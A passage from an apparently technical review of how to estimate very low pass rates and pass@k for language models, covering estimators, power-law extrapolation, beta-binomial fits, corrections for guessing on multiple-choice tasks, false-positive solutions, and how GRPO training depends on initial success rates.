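With r = 1, the only unbiased rule scores a problem as 1 if the first attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. This discards the results of every later attempt, so no useful correction exists.

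The bias shrinks the ratio between two problems' expected estimates but preserves their order. With r = 1, a tenfold improvement from 0.1% to 1% raises the expected estimate only 6.7 times. Averaging over a benchmark doesn't remove the bias, since every problem's estimate is too high on average. An evaluator should not compare 1/K for one model with c/n for another.

The corrected estimate is unbiased but still noisy. At p = 1% and r = 2 successes, its standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points, nearly twice p. With r = 1, a first success on attempt 100 is compatible with any p from about 0.025% to 3.7%. For larger r, the relative error is roughly 1/√r, so reducing it to about 30% requires ten successes, or about 10,000 attempts on a problem with p = 0.1%.

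### Why the average follows a power law

Some forecasts need pass@k for a k much larger than the number of samples it is practical to draw. The unbiased estimator requires at least k samples, so researchers instead extrapolate from smaller k. To do this, they must know the shape of the pass@k curve.

Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the negative logarithm of average pass@k often falls as a power law, a·k^(−b), so each tenfold increase in attempts reduces it by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noted that this seems to conflict with the formula for a single problem, where (1 − p)^k falls exponentially, which is much faster than any power law. They confirmed the exponential fall on 128 mathematics problems attempted by Pythia, a family of open models, and on 159 harmful requests that attackers used to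 try to get past the safeguards of commercial and open models.

The two findings fit together because benchmarks mix problems of very different difficulty. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/k, and most of those still unsolved have p below about 1/k. The average therefore improves only as fast as this remaining group shrinks. For a concrete case, suppose pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share unsolved after k attempts is

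∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. On a single problem with p = 10%, the chance of still having no success falls from 35% to 0.003% over the same range.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of pass rates near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies this density near zero. A small b means many very hard problems and slow improvement. The theorem also accounts for an exception. Attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so there was no large group of nearly impossible requests, and the curve fell faster than a power law.

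The exponent b therefore describes a benchmark's mix of problem difficulties for one model. It cannot be used to predict how more attempts will affect the model's success on any particular problem, let alone how training will.

### Straight lines and better fits

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so analysts often calculate average pass@k for each k up to the number of samples, fit a line to the logarithms, and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on the line come from the same samples and are not independent. On one problem, the number of successes determines the estimate for every k, so a hundred points may carry no more information than that one number. The points also have different variances, which ordinary regression ignores. When analysts plot pass@k itself, the extended line eventually exceeds 100%, which happened often enough in the tests that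 Kazdan and colleagues had to cap the predictions.

Extrapolating from small k can mislead even when the measured points are accurate. Suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten, and a straight line through these two points on log-log axes predicts 0.5% at 1,000 attempts. The true value is 5.1%, because the second term starts small but shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates.

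Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting the distribution of pass rates instead of the curve. They sort problems into bins by measured pass rate, with one bin for rates too small to detect, and find the distribution that best matches the bin counts. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the relative error was about ten times smaller than with a straight-line fit. Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, later found that this binning exaggerates the number of very hard problems and makes predictions for large k too low.

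Their replacement works directly with the counts. It assumes that the pass rates follow a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If problem i has s successes in b attempts, the probability of that count is

P(s) = C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the *beta-binomial* model. The analyst finds the α and β that make all the observed counts together most probable, and then calculates

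average pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

A problem with no successes needs no special treatment, since it simply contributes P(0).

With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, for instance, the average pass rate is 10%, and the model predicts a pass@100 of 80% and a pass@1,000 of 93%. If every problem had a pass rate of exactly 10%, pass@100 would exceed 99.99%. The difference comes entirely from the hard problems. For large k, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−α).

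### Where to spend the samples

Sampling easy problems more does little to improve estimates of pass@k at large k, because a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a success whether p is 25% or 75%. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. At first, this means trying all unsolved problems in turn and setting each aside after its first success. The search for second successes begins only when every problem has one. The procedure resembles PassUntil with a shared budget and a value of r that rises as the budget allows.

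Stopping after a success would bias the raw rate c/n, as in PassUntil. It would not affect the beta-binomial fit in the same way, because the choice of problems depends only on past results and so doesn't change which α and β make the counts most probable.

Kazdan and colleagues also work out the best allocation for a simpler estimator when the true pass rates are known. A problem with pass rate p should get samples in proportion to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, the most informative problems have a pass rate of about 0.05%. Problems far below that rate should get fewer samples because they will probably remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Their practical rule doesn't make this reduction, so it keeps sampling impossible problems.

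Kazdan and colleagues tested the whole method on stored results from Code Contests, MATH and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), with 10,000 attempts per problem. They used a small part of these attempts to predict pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000, and treated the value from all 10,000 as the true one. Their predictions were the closest across models and datasets, and for some models the mean squared error was more than ten times smaller than with the other methods. But the other methods used the same number of samples for every problem, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from how samples were allocated. Kazdan and colleagues say they could not easily isolate the effect of allocation on these data.

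A synthetic test does separate the two. It used 64 problems with pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, a total of 256 samples, and k = 1,000. The figures are mean squared errors, with their square roots in percentage points:

| Fitting method | Equal allocation | Adaptive allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.000017 (0.4 points) | 0.000006 (0.2 points) |
| Binned distribution | 0.030204 (17 points) | 0.002609 (5 points) |

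In this test, the better fit matters far more than the allocation. However, the test favours the beta-binomial model because evenly spread success rates follow a beta distribution (α = β = 1). Success rates on real benchmarks may not follow any beta distribution, in which case the prediction can be wrong even with unlimited samples.

Adaptive allocation helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones. When most problems were hard, it made little difference because there were few easy problems whose samples could be reallocated. Forecasters who study tasks at chance level usually have mostly hard problems, so they can expect to save few samples.

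### Pooling, averages and rankings

The beta-binomial model is a simple case of *hierarchical* estimation, in which the results on all the problems inform the estimate for each one. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2026) applies several such models to three coding benchmarks, both to estimate pass@k for each benchmark as a whole and to judge when more sampling is likely to help. One version adds *zero inflation*, which allows some problems to have a pass rate of exactly zero, so average pass@k can level off below 100% as k grows. Verine and colleagues found this version particularly informative where many problems had rates at or near zero.

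Zero inflation can estimate how many problems are impossible, but not which ones. Suppose that in the fitted model, 20% of problems are impossible and the rest follow the beta distribution above, with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5. A problem with 100 failures in 100 attempts then has about a 55% chance of being impossible. Every such problem gets the same 55%, so the estimate can't be used to predict which of them will show progress.

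Pooling has the same limitation for problems with some successes. *DIAG* (2026), which uses the method to choose mathematics topics for training data, writes the pooled estimate as

(c + κp̄) / (n + κ)

where p̄ is the overall rate and κ sets how strongly the formula pulls each estimate towards it. If every problem has the same n, this rises steadily with c, so the ranking is exactly that of the raw counts and all ties remain. With unequal n the ranking can change, often for the better. Take p̄ = 5% and κ = 20. A problem with 1 success in 10 attempts has a higher raw rate than one with 8 in 100, but its pooled estimate is lower, at 6.7% compared with 7.5%. This is useful after adaptive sampling, when a problem that happened to succeed on its third attempt would otherwise have a rate of 33%.

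Pooling therefore improves the estimate of a benchmark average more than it improves the ranking of individual problems, but a forecast of what a model will learn depends mainly on the ranking. Errors on individual problems partly cancel in an average, while a correct ranking requires each rate to be accurate enough to compare with the next. With 1,000 samples each, a problem with p = 0.2% has more successes than one with p = 0.1% only about 61% of the time. They tie about 21% of the time and are in the wrong order the remaining 18%. With 10,000 samples each, the order is right about 96% of the time.

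Rankings of models are also unstable when samples are few, as *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) found on mathematics competitions. The paper recommends ranking models by estimated success probability, with an interval around each estimate. Under its protocol, an evaluator adds samples until the intervals are narrow enough and declares a difference only when they do not overlap. The same rule would work for comparing problems or tasks, though it may require thousands of samples for each when success rates are near zero.

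A forecaster can distinguish between problems with no successes only by using more samples or other evidence. Hu and colleagues used the model's *loss* on a reference answer, which is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability. Loss takes a single calculation and can be measured even when 100,000 samples contain no success. But a model may assign a low probability to one written solution and still reach the right answer in another way, and Hu and colleagues found that problems with the same loss could have different pass rates.

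## Correcting for chance and lucky answers

Even a carefully measured success rate can be misleading if the successes are guesses. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing about the subject and picks at random is right 25% of the time. Its pass@8 is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%, and its pass@16 is about 99%. Without a correction for guessing, pass@k on these questions is therefore almost useless as a measure of what a model can do.

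### Subtracting the guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses the rest. If guessing alone earns a score of g, the model's total score is s = q + (1 − q)g, so

q = (s − g) / (1 − g)

where s and g must use the same k. A model that scores 40% on single attempts at four-option questions has a corrected score of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. If it really knows 20% of the answers, its expected pass@8 is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 92%, and the correction gives (0.92 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), which is 20% again.

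The two corrected scores agree on average, but the second is much noisier. As g approaches 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies every error in s. The following figures are for a test of 100 questions, of which the model knows 20, with k answers drawn per question:

| k | Guessing score g | Expected score s | Change in corrected score from one more solved question | Standard error of corrected score |
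|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 40.0% | 1.3 points | 5 points |
| 8 | 90.0% | 92.0% | 10 points | 27 points |
| 16 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 100 points | 89 points |

The formula also assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, its single-attempt score is still 40%, but its pass@8 is 98.3% and the corrected value is 83%. For multiple-choice tasks, averaging the pass rate over many samples and correcting that average at k = 1 is therefore safer. Extra samples then reduce noise without raising the score expected from guessing.

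### Models do not guess evenly

A model that always picks "A" has a pass rate of 1 on questions where A is correct and 0 on the others. If the correct answers are evenly distributed, its average pass rate is 25%, the same as a random guesser's. Its pass@8 is also 25%, because repeating the same answer never helps. Correcting this score with g = 90% gives about −650%.

Real models show a weaker form of this habit. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks and found that the models prefer particular option labels. The researchers traced this preference mainly to the probabilities models give to the label tokens themselves, whatever the options contain. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that such studies looked at first-token probabilities, and that instruction-tuned models might behave differently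 when they write out an answer. The bias therefore has to be measured in the format the forecast uses.

Wrong answers also cluster when models reason in writing. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from two post-trained Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode on and off, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond, they matched 61% to 77% of the time, compared with 33% if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. On ten-option questions, they matched 59% to 77% of the time, compared with 11% for an even spread.

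This clustering lowers the pass@k that guessing can reach. Suppose a model picks a favourite option 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, and its favourite is unrelated to the correct answer. Its average pass rate is 25%, the same as for uniform guessing, but its pass@8 is about 68% instead of the 90% that uniform guessing would give. Uneven guessing with the same average pass rate always gives a pass@k at or below the uniform figure. Correcting uneven guessing with the uniform figure subtracts too much and can hide real ability.

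The error goes the other way when a model can guess well. If A is the correct answer to 35% of the questions, always picking A scores 35%. The options may also contain clues, such as one option being far more detailed than the others. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which models received the options without the question. In 11 of 12 cases, they still scored higher than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

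### Measuring or removing the guesses

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the options before every sample. The model that always picks "A" is then right a quarter of the time on every question, so the uniform formula applies to it. Position can matter a great deal; in an experiment by Ding (2026), reported by Althoubi, the accuracy of majority voting fell from 50% to 29% once the options were permuted. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, permutes the options on a small number of questions to estimate the model's preference for each label, then removes that preference from its predictions on the rest. Neither shuffling nor PriDe removes a preference for the content of an option.

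A stricter approach gives credit only when the model stays right as the options change. CircularEval, described by Eltahir and colleagues, accepts a four-option question only if the model answers correctly under all four rotations of the options. A random guesser would do this once in 256 attempts. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) also replaces wrong options with "none of the above" and reduces questions to pairs of options, which makes 26 versions of a five-option question. It counts a question only if the model is right on at least a chosen share of the versions. GPT-4o's score on medical exam questions fell by at least ten percentage points when it had to be right on every version. Such rules remove lucky guesses, but they also reject a model that is only beginning to learn a task.

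An empirical baseline replaces the assumed value of g with a measured one. The evaluator removes the question, keeps the options, samples the model as before, and uses the resulting pass@k as g. This value includes the effects of both label preferences and clues in the options. Correcting with it can also subtract some real knowledge, since a model may infer the question from the options. For reading tests, the evaluator can instead remove the passage. Eltahir and colleagues found that models lost an average of 43% of their accuracy this way on RACE, a set of school reading exams, so more than half of their score did not depend on the passages.

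Eltahir and colleagues' *answer pooling* makes guessing harder without writing new questions. The evaluator takes N questions that share a passage, image or topic, puts all M of their options into one list, and asks the model to assign one option to each question, using each option at most once. A random assignment gets every question right with probability

(M − N)! / M!

For five four-option questions, N is 5 and M is 20, so the probability of guessing all five correctly is about 5 in 10 million, compared with about 1 in 1,000 when guessing each question separately. For a single question, the probability of guessing correctly falls from 25% to 5%.

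All eleven text models that Eltahir and colleagues tested lost accuracy under pooling. On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages, the loss ranged from 3 percentage points for the strongest model to 24 for the weakest. They attribute the loss to *elimination credit*, the part of the score that a model earns by ruling out poor options without recognising the right one. When they kept the list equally long but filled it with answers to unrelated questions, every text model scored at least as well on QuALITY as under ordinary multiple choice. This supports their explanation because it rules out the longer prompt as the cause.

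Elimination matters for forecasts because it most inflates the scores of weak models, whose future performance we want to predict. But pooling has only a limited effect when single questions are sampled repeatedly. A guesser with a 5% chance per attempt still has a pass@8 of 34% and a pass@100 of over 99%. Counting only fully correct groups solves this, since even 10,000 random assignments would include a fully correct one only about 0.5% of the time, but the model must then solve all five questions in the same attempt. Pooling also requires that no option in the list answers a second question, which Eltahir and colleagues checked with three screening models. Their study took one answer per prompt, so it is unknown how real models' guesses add up over thousands of pooled samples.

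Removing all the answer options usually lowers the guessing rate the most. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) dropped all multiple-choice questions from their visual benchmarks before comparing pass@k.

Open-ended questions can still have few plausible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems, and the test set had only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that the paper used as its base model, solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. This perfect score is poor evidence of reasoning, because picking at random from the 30 answers would give a pass@100 of 97%. AIME competition problems are harder to guess because their answers are whole numbers from 0 to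 999, but random picks from that range would still hit a given answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

Models don't pick numbers uniformly, so a forecaster needs to estimate how often a wrong method produces the right number. One rough way is to compare the model's answers to each problem with the correct answers to other problems in the same task. If 0.3% of answers match by accident, a pass rate of 0.4% is weak evidence that the model can solve the task. This estimate is too low when a problem reveals something about its answer, for instance that it must be a fraction between 0 and 1.

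### Declaring a task above chance

Even with the right guessing rate, a model may score above it by luck. A one-sided *binomial test* gives the probability that guessing would do at least as well. With n questions and a guessing rate of g, the probability of c or more correct answers is

Σ C(n, j) g^j (1 − g)^(n−j), with j running from c to n

If a model guesses at random on 100 four-option questions, the probability of 33 or more correct answers is 4.5%, and that of 32 or more is 6.9%. A score therefore needs to be at least 33 to count as above chance at the usual 5% level. If the questions have different numbers of options, each needs its own guessing rate, and the number of correct guesses follows a Poisson binomial distribution.

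A model that fails the test may still be better than chance. A model with a true success rate of 30% answers at least 33 of 100 questions correctly only about 29% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the threshold drops to about 27.4%, and the same model passes about 97% of the time.

Repeated samples of one question can't replace new questions. Suppose a model always picks "A" on a test of 20 four-choice questions, and A is correct on eight of them. With 100 samples per question, 800 of its 2,000 answers are correct. If an analyst treats these as answers to 2,000 separate questions, the result is more than 15 standard deviations above chance. But the model has made only 20 independent guesses, and a random guesser gets eight or more of 20 right about 10% of the time.

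The usual correction divides the number of samples per question, m, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two results on the same question. With ρ = 0.5, 100 samples of one question carry about as much information as single answers to two questions. Althoubi's confidence intervals account for this correlation by resampling whole questions instead of individual answers. If the options are shuffled every time, many samples can establish that a model is above chance on one question, but not that it has the ability the task is meant to test.

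Testing many tasks produces false positives even if each test is sound. If a model is at chance on all 200 tasks in a pool, testing each at the 5% level yields about 10 false emergences. These false positives also distort the evaluation of a forecast. If 40 of the 200 tasks really emerge, about eight of the other 160 will appear to, so about a sixth of the apparent emergences are due to chance and no predictor could have foreseen them.

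The *Holm-Bonferroni* procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm. With 200 tests, the analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Althoubi applied the procedure to 280 comparisons between majority voting and methods that weight votes by confidence. Chance alone would produce 14 improvements at the 5% level. Five appeared, and none remained significant after the correction.

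On a pool of 200 tasks, the first threshold is 0.025%, which requires at least 42 correct answers out of 100 four-option questions. A model with a true rate of 30% would score that high less than 1% of the time. An evaluator who fears missing a dangerous ability may do better to keep the 5% threshold and retest the flagged tasks on new questions. Of 10 false alarms, an average of 0.5 would pass the second test.

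### The best of several prompts

Because base models are so sensitive to prompts, evaluators often try several and report the best score. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that such a score should be compared with the best of equally many random guessers. If F(c) is the probability that one guesser gets at most c of n questions right, the probability that all t guessers do is F(c)^t. The expected best accuracy is therefore

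(1/n) Σ c × [F(c)^t − F(c − 1)^t], with c running from 0 to n

On 100 two-option questions, the best of 10 random guessers scores 57.5% on average, while a single guesser averages 50%. Taking the best of several guessers also affects the test above. On 100 four-option questions, a single guesser gets at least 33 right 4.5% of the time, but the best of 10 does so 37% of the time.

This baseline also applies to the best of several complete runs with one prompt, but not to pass@k, which takes the best answer to each question separately. Ten random guesses at each of 100 two-option questions give a pass@10 of 99.9%, while the best of the ten runs scores only about 57.5%.

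Yauney and Mimno tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench, with up to 200 choices of worked examples for each. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the expected best score of the random guessers. Most of these cases came from a few tasks, such as identifying languages and spotting logical fallacies. Yauney and Mimno had compressed the models heavily to make the setting difficult. When they reanalysed published results from stronger set-ups, only 3% to 10% of the results above ordinary chance failed the stricter comparison.

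The calculation assumes independent guessers, but one model's answers under different prompts tend to agree, so the expected maximum is probably too high and the comparison too strict. With enough questions, a forecaster can avoid the problem by using some of them to choose the prompt and testing it once on the rest.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Guessing baselines can't detect when a model makes two errors that cancel out, or assumes what it should prove and happens to be right. People have to read the solutions to find such cases. Yue and colleagues did this for problems that a model solved in some, but fewer than 5%, of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. The figure was five of six on AIME 2024, after they left out an ambiguous case, and seven of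 eight on visual problems.

These checks show that rare successes on such problems are often more than luck. But the samples are small, and five of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%. The checks also pass a problem if even one of its correct answers has valid reasoning. If only one of 20 correct answers does, the problem passes, although its pass rate is 20 times the model's rate of real solutions.

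An earlier check appears in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, a model that Google trained on mathematical text. The 62-billion-parameter version solved 84.5% of the MATH benchmark at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Its developers inspected problems that majority voting got wrong and for which only one sampled answer was correct. They estimated that about 30% of those correct answers were false positives, meaning their reasoning was faulty or incomplete, and concluded that the true pass@256 was still above 68%. Across all correct answers on MATH, they estimated that only 8% were false positives.

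Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same pattern in newer instruction-tuned models. Human annotators marked a correct answer as a false positive if the solution skipped essential steps, used faulty logic, miscalculated, or misunderstood a concept. This definition is strict, since a model that skips steps may still have solved the problem. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks, and more common in the general-purpose Llama models than in the specialised Qwen mathematics models. They affected pass@k more than they affected methods that pick one answer.

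Human checks are too slow for thousands of samples, so some researchers use another model as the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters checks each solution several times, and the paper reports results for accepting a solution when at least one check approves it, when most do, and when all do. The paper also reports, from manual inspection, that the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, frequently reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' result, because a model can solve a problem many times with flawed reasoning and once with valid reasoning.

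Model judges make mistakes too, and in Wang and colleagues' tests even GPT-4o was poor at spotting false positives. Large k makes this worse, since one wrongly approved solution is enough to count a problem as solved. If a problem has 20 flawed solutions with the right answer and the judge has an independent 10% chance of approving each one, it will approve at least one 88% of the time. Repeating the check doesn't help with flaws that the judge consistently misses.

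Yue and colleagues treat code as a safer test because a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by guesswork, but that depends on how complete the unit tests are. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues in which incomplete tests let through a growing share of wrong programs as the number of attempts rose.

Whether a forecaster should remove flawed solutions that reach correct answers depends on what is being predicted. A verifier that checks only final answers rewards these solutions too, so the unfiltered success rate describes what training will reinforce. Predicting whether the model will really be able to solve such problems requires the filtered rate. Wang and colleagues warn that training on false positives may mainly teach a model the answers.

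### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues propose removing luck with a threshold. Their measure, *Cover@τ*, is the share of problems whose pass rate is at least τ:

Cover@τ = (number of problems with p ≥ τ) / (number of problems)

A model with a 50% pass rate on every problem has a Cover@0.4 of 100% and a Cover@0.8 of zero. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both, although the two models have the same pass@1. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

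pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

For one problem with pass rate p, Cover@τ is 1 up to τ = p and 0 above it, so the integral is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over problems gives the general result. With k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. As k grows, the weight shifts towards lower thresholds, and the weighted mean threshold is 1/(k + 1), so pass@1,000 mostly reflects whether pass rates exceed about 0.1%. At that level, pass@k counts lucky guesses the same as real but rare solutions.

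On a harder set of OMEGA probability problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a higher pass@k at large k than versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. Its coverage was also high for τ below 0.01 but dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. Dragoi and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the model's ability is far more limited than pass@k suggests. But Cover@τ is based only on final answers, so we can't tell from the drop whether the rare successes were guesses or valid solutions.

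A high threshold filters out lucky guesses, but it can also remove evidence that a forecast needs. For example, a problem that the model solves by valid reasoning in 0.4% of attempts fails a threshold of 2.5%. The threshold should therefore depend on the task's guessing rate. With 30 equally likely answers, it must be above 3.3%, and somewhat higher if there are few samples. At τ = 5% and 100 samples, a guesser gets the required five correct answers about a quarter of the time. If a guesser would answer an open question correctly only once in a million attempts, the threshold can be 0.1% or lower.

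The answer format can matter more than the threshold. Suppose a model solves a question by reasoning in 0.4% of attempts and otherwise guesses. If the question has four shuffled options, the model's pass rate is 25.3%, and an evaluator would need about 130,000 samples for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from the 25% guessing rate at the 5% significance level. If the same question has an open answer that a guess gets right one time in a million, 10,000 samples would contain about 40 correct answers, while guessing alone would produce an average of 0.01.

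## How much initial success training needs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one during training. A pass rate of 0.1% may therefore be no better than zero if the model generates only eight answers to each problem in total. The minimum pass rate needed for training to work depends on the algorithm, the training budget and the reward.

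### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the usual algorithm for RLVR, judges each answer against other answers to the same problem:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to one problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage*, A = (r − m)/s, where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation.
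4. The update makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If c of the G answers are correct, then m = c/G and s = √(m(1 − m)), so

A(correct) = √((1 − m)/m) and A(wrong) = −√(m/(1 − m))

When one of eight answers is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38. When four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has −1. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when it is the only one than when it is one of several.

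If all eight answers are wrong, the average reward is 0 and so is every difference from it. No answer is better than the others, and the update has nothing to reinforce. The same happens when all eight are right. (In practice, programs add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Since all G answers are right with probability p^G and wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, the chance of a useful group is

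1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | Chance of a useful group, G = 8 | Average visits to the problem per useful group, G = 8 | Chance of a useful group, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 24.8% | 4 | 89.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 | 47.4% |
| 0.005 | 3.9% | 25 | 27.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 | 6.2% |

*CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) uses the same expression to calculate how many sampled answers contribute to training. It estimates that a problem with a pass rate of 0.1% may need groups of 10,000 or more answers for a stable update. A group of that size would contain about ten correct answers, whereas a group of eight with any correct answers would almost always have just one, which might be a fluke.

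The formula also helps explain why a pass rate can stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise quickly. Suppose that each useful group raises a low pass rate p by 40% of its current value. With G = 8, each visit to a problem produces a useful group with probability of about 8p, so the pass rate grows by about 0.4p × 8p = 3.2p² per visit. Because growth is proportional to p², a problem that starts at 0.5% takes about seven times as long to double its pass rate as one that starts at 3.5%. This simplified model has no threshold below which learning is impossible, but a training run of fixed length will end before problems with very low starting pass rates improve much.

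### What the formula leaves out

Training usually visits each problem more than once. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, the training runs drew 32 answers per problem in each of ten passes through the data, 320 in all. If pass rates stayed constant during training, a problem with a pass rate of 0.5% would have an 80% chance of at least one success, and a problem at 0.1% would have a 27% chance. With 16 answers in each of three passes, the chances would be 21% and 5%. A forecaster should therefore consider the total number of training samples per problem when choosing a threshold.

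Larger groups are not always worth the extra computation. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also compared groups of 5 and 64 on 10,000 grade-school problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. Both group sizes led to similar final pass@k. The model learned more from each problem with groups of 64, but needed much less computation to reach the same accuracy with groups of 5. This doesn't contradict Chen, Gao and Wu's advice to use large groups, because these problems could have pass rates of up to about 12%, far above 0.1%.

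The formula also treats p as fixed until the model solves the problem. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so successes on easier problems can raise the pass rate on harder ones. A model that learns on easy problems to finish its calculations and box its answer will do the same on hard ones. It can also learn the right format from partial rewards. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, so the model could learn the format even from a group with no correct answers.

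A pass rate too low for reinforcement learning may not rule out supervised fine-tuning, which needs no sampled success because the model learns from solutions that someone else wrote. For problems that their model solves less than 5% of the time, Chen, Gao and Wu fine-tune it on several solutions to each problem and start reinforcement learning only when its pass rate reaches 5%. On held-out problems in combinatorics and probability, their full method raised the accuracy of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 2.6% to 14.2%, while reinforcement learning alone reached 3.5%. The full method also used larger groups and merged several training runs, so the fine-tuning accounts for only part of the difference.

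### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a mathematical account of how pre-training prepares a model for later training. Their central quantity is *coverage*, the probability that the model places on good answers. To measure it, they compare the model q with a reference distribution π that produces good answers:

Cov_N(π ‖ q) = P[π(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N]

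Here x is a random prompt, y is an answer drawn from the reference distribution, and N is a number of attempts. The *coverage profile* is the share of reference answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of their reference probability, so a lower value means better coverage.

The profile is directly related to pass rates when the reference π is the model's own distribution q with all wrong answers removed. If the model solves a problem with probability p, removing the wrong answers multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1/p, so π/q is 1/p for those answers. Cov_1,000 is then the share of problems with a pass rate of 0.1% or less, if we also count problems the model can never solve.

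Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a reward function picks the best. When the number of samples is proportional to N, the gap between the reference's average reward and that of best-of-N is of the same order as Cov_N. They have no such theorem for GRPO, and write that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary there but that this case is less well understood. The evidence for the step from sampling to training is therefore experimental.

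They also explain why coverage can predict later success better than *cross-entropy loss*, the quantity that pre-training minimises. Apart from a constant, cross-entropy is the average of log(π/q), known as the KL divergence. Coverage depends instead on how often log(π/q) exceeds log N. Two invented models show the difference, with a reference that always gives the single correct answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
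|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 10% on every problem | 100% on nine problems in ten, one in 10 billion on the tenth |
| KL divergence | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| pass@1 | 10% | 90% |
| pass@100 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The two models have the same loss, but B is far better with one attempt and A is better with a hundred. Under GRPO, A would have both correct and incorrect answers to learn from on every problem. B would have almost nothing to learn from, because its answers to each problem would be all correct or all incorrect.

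Loss also adds up over the tokens of an answer, so it tends to grow with length. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

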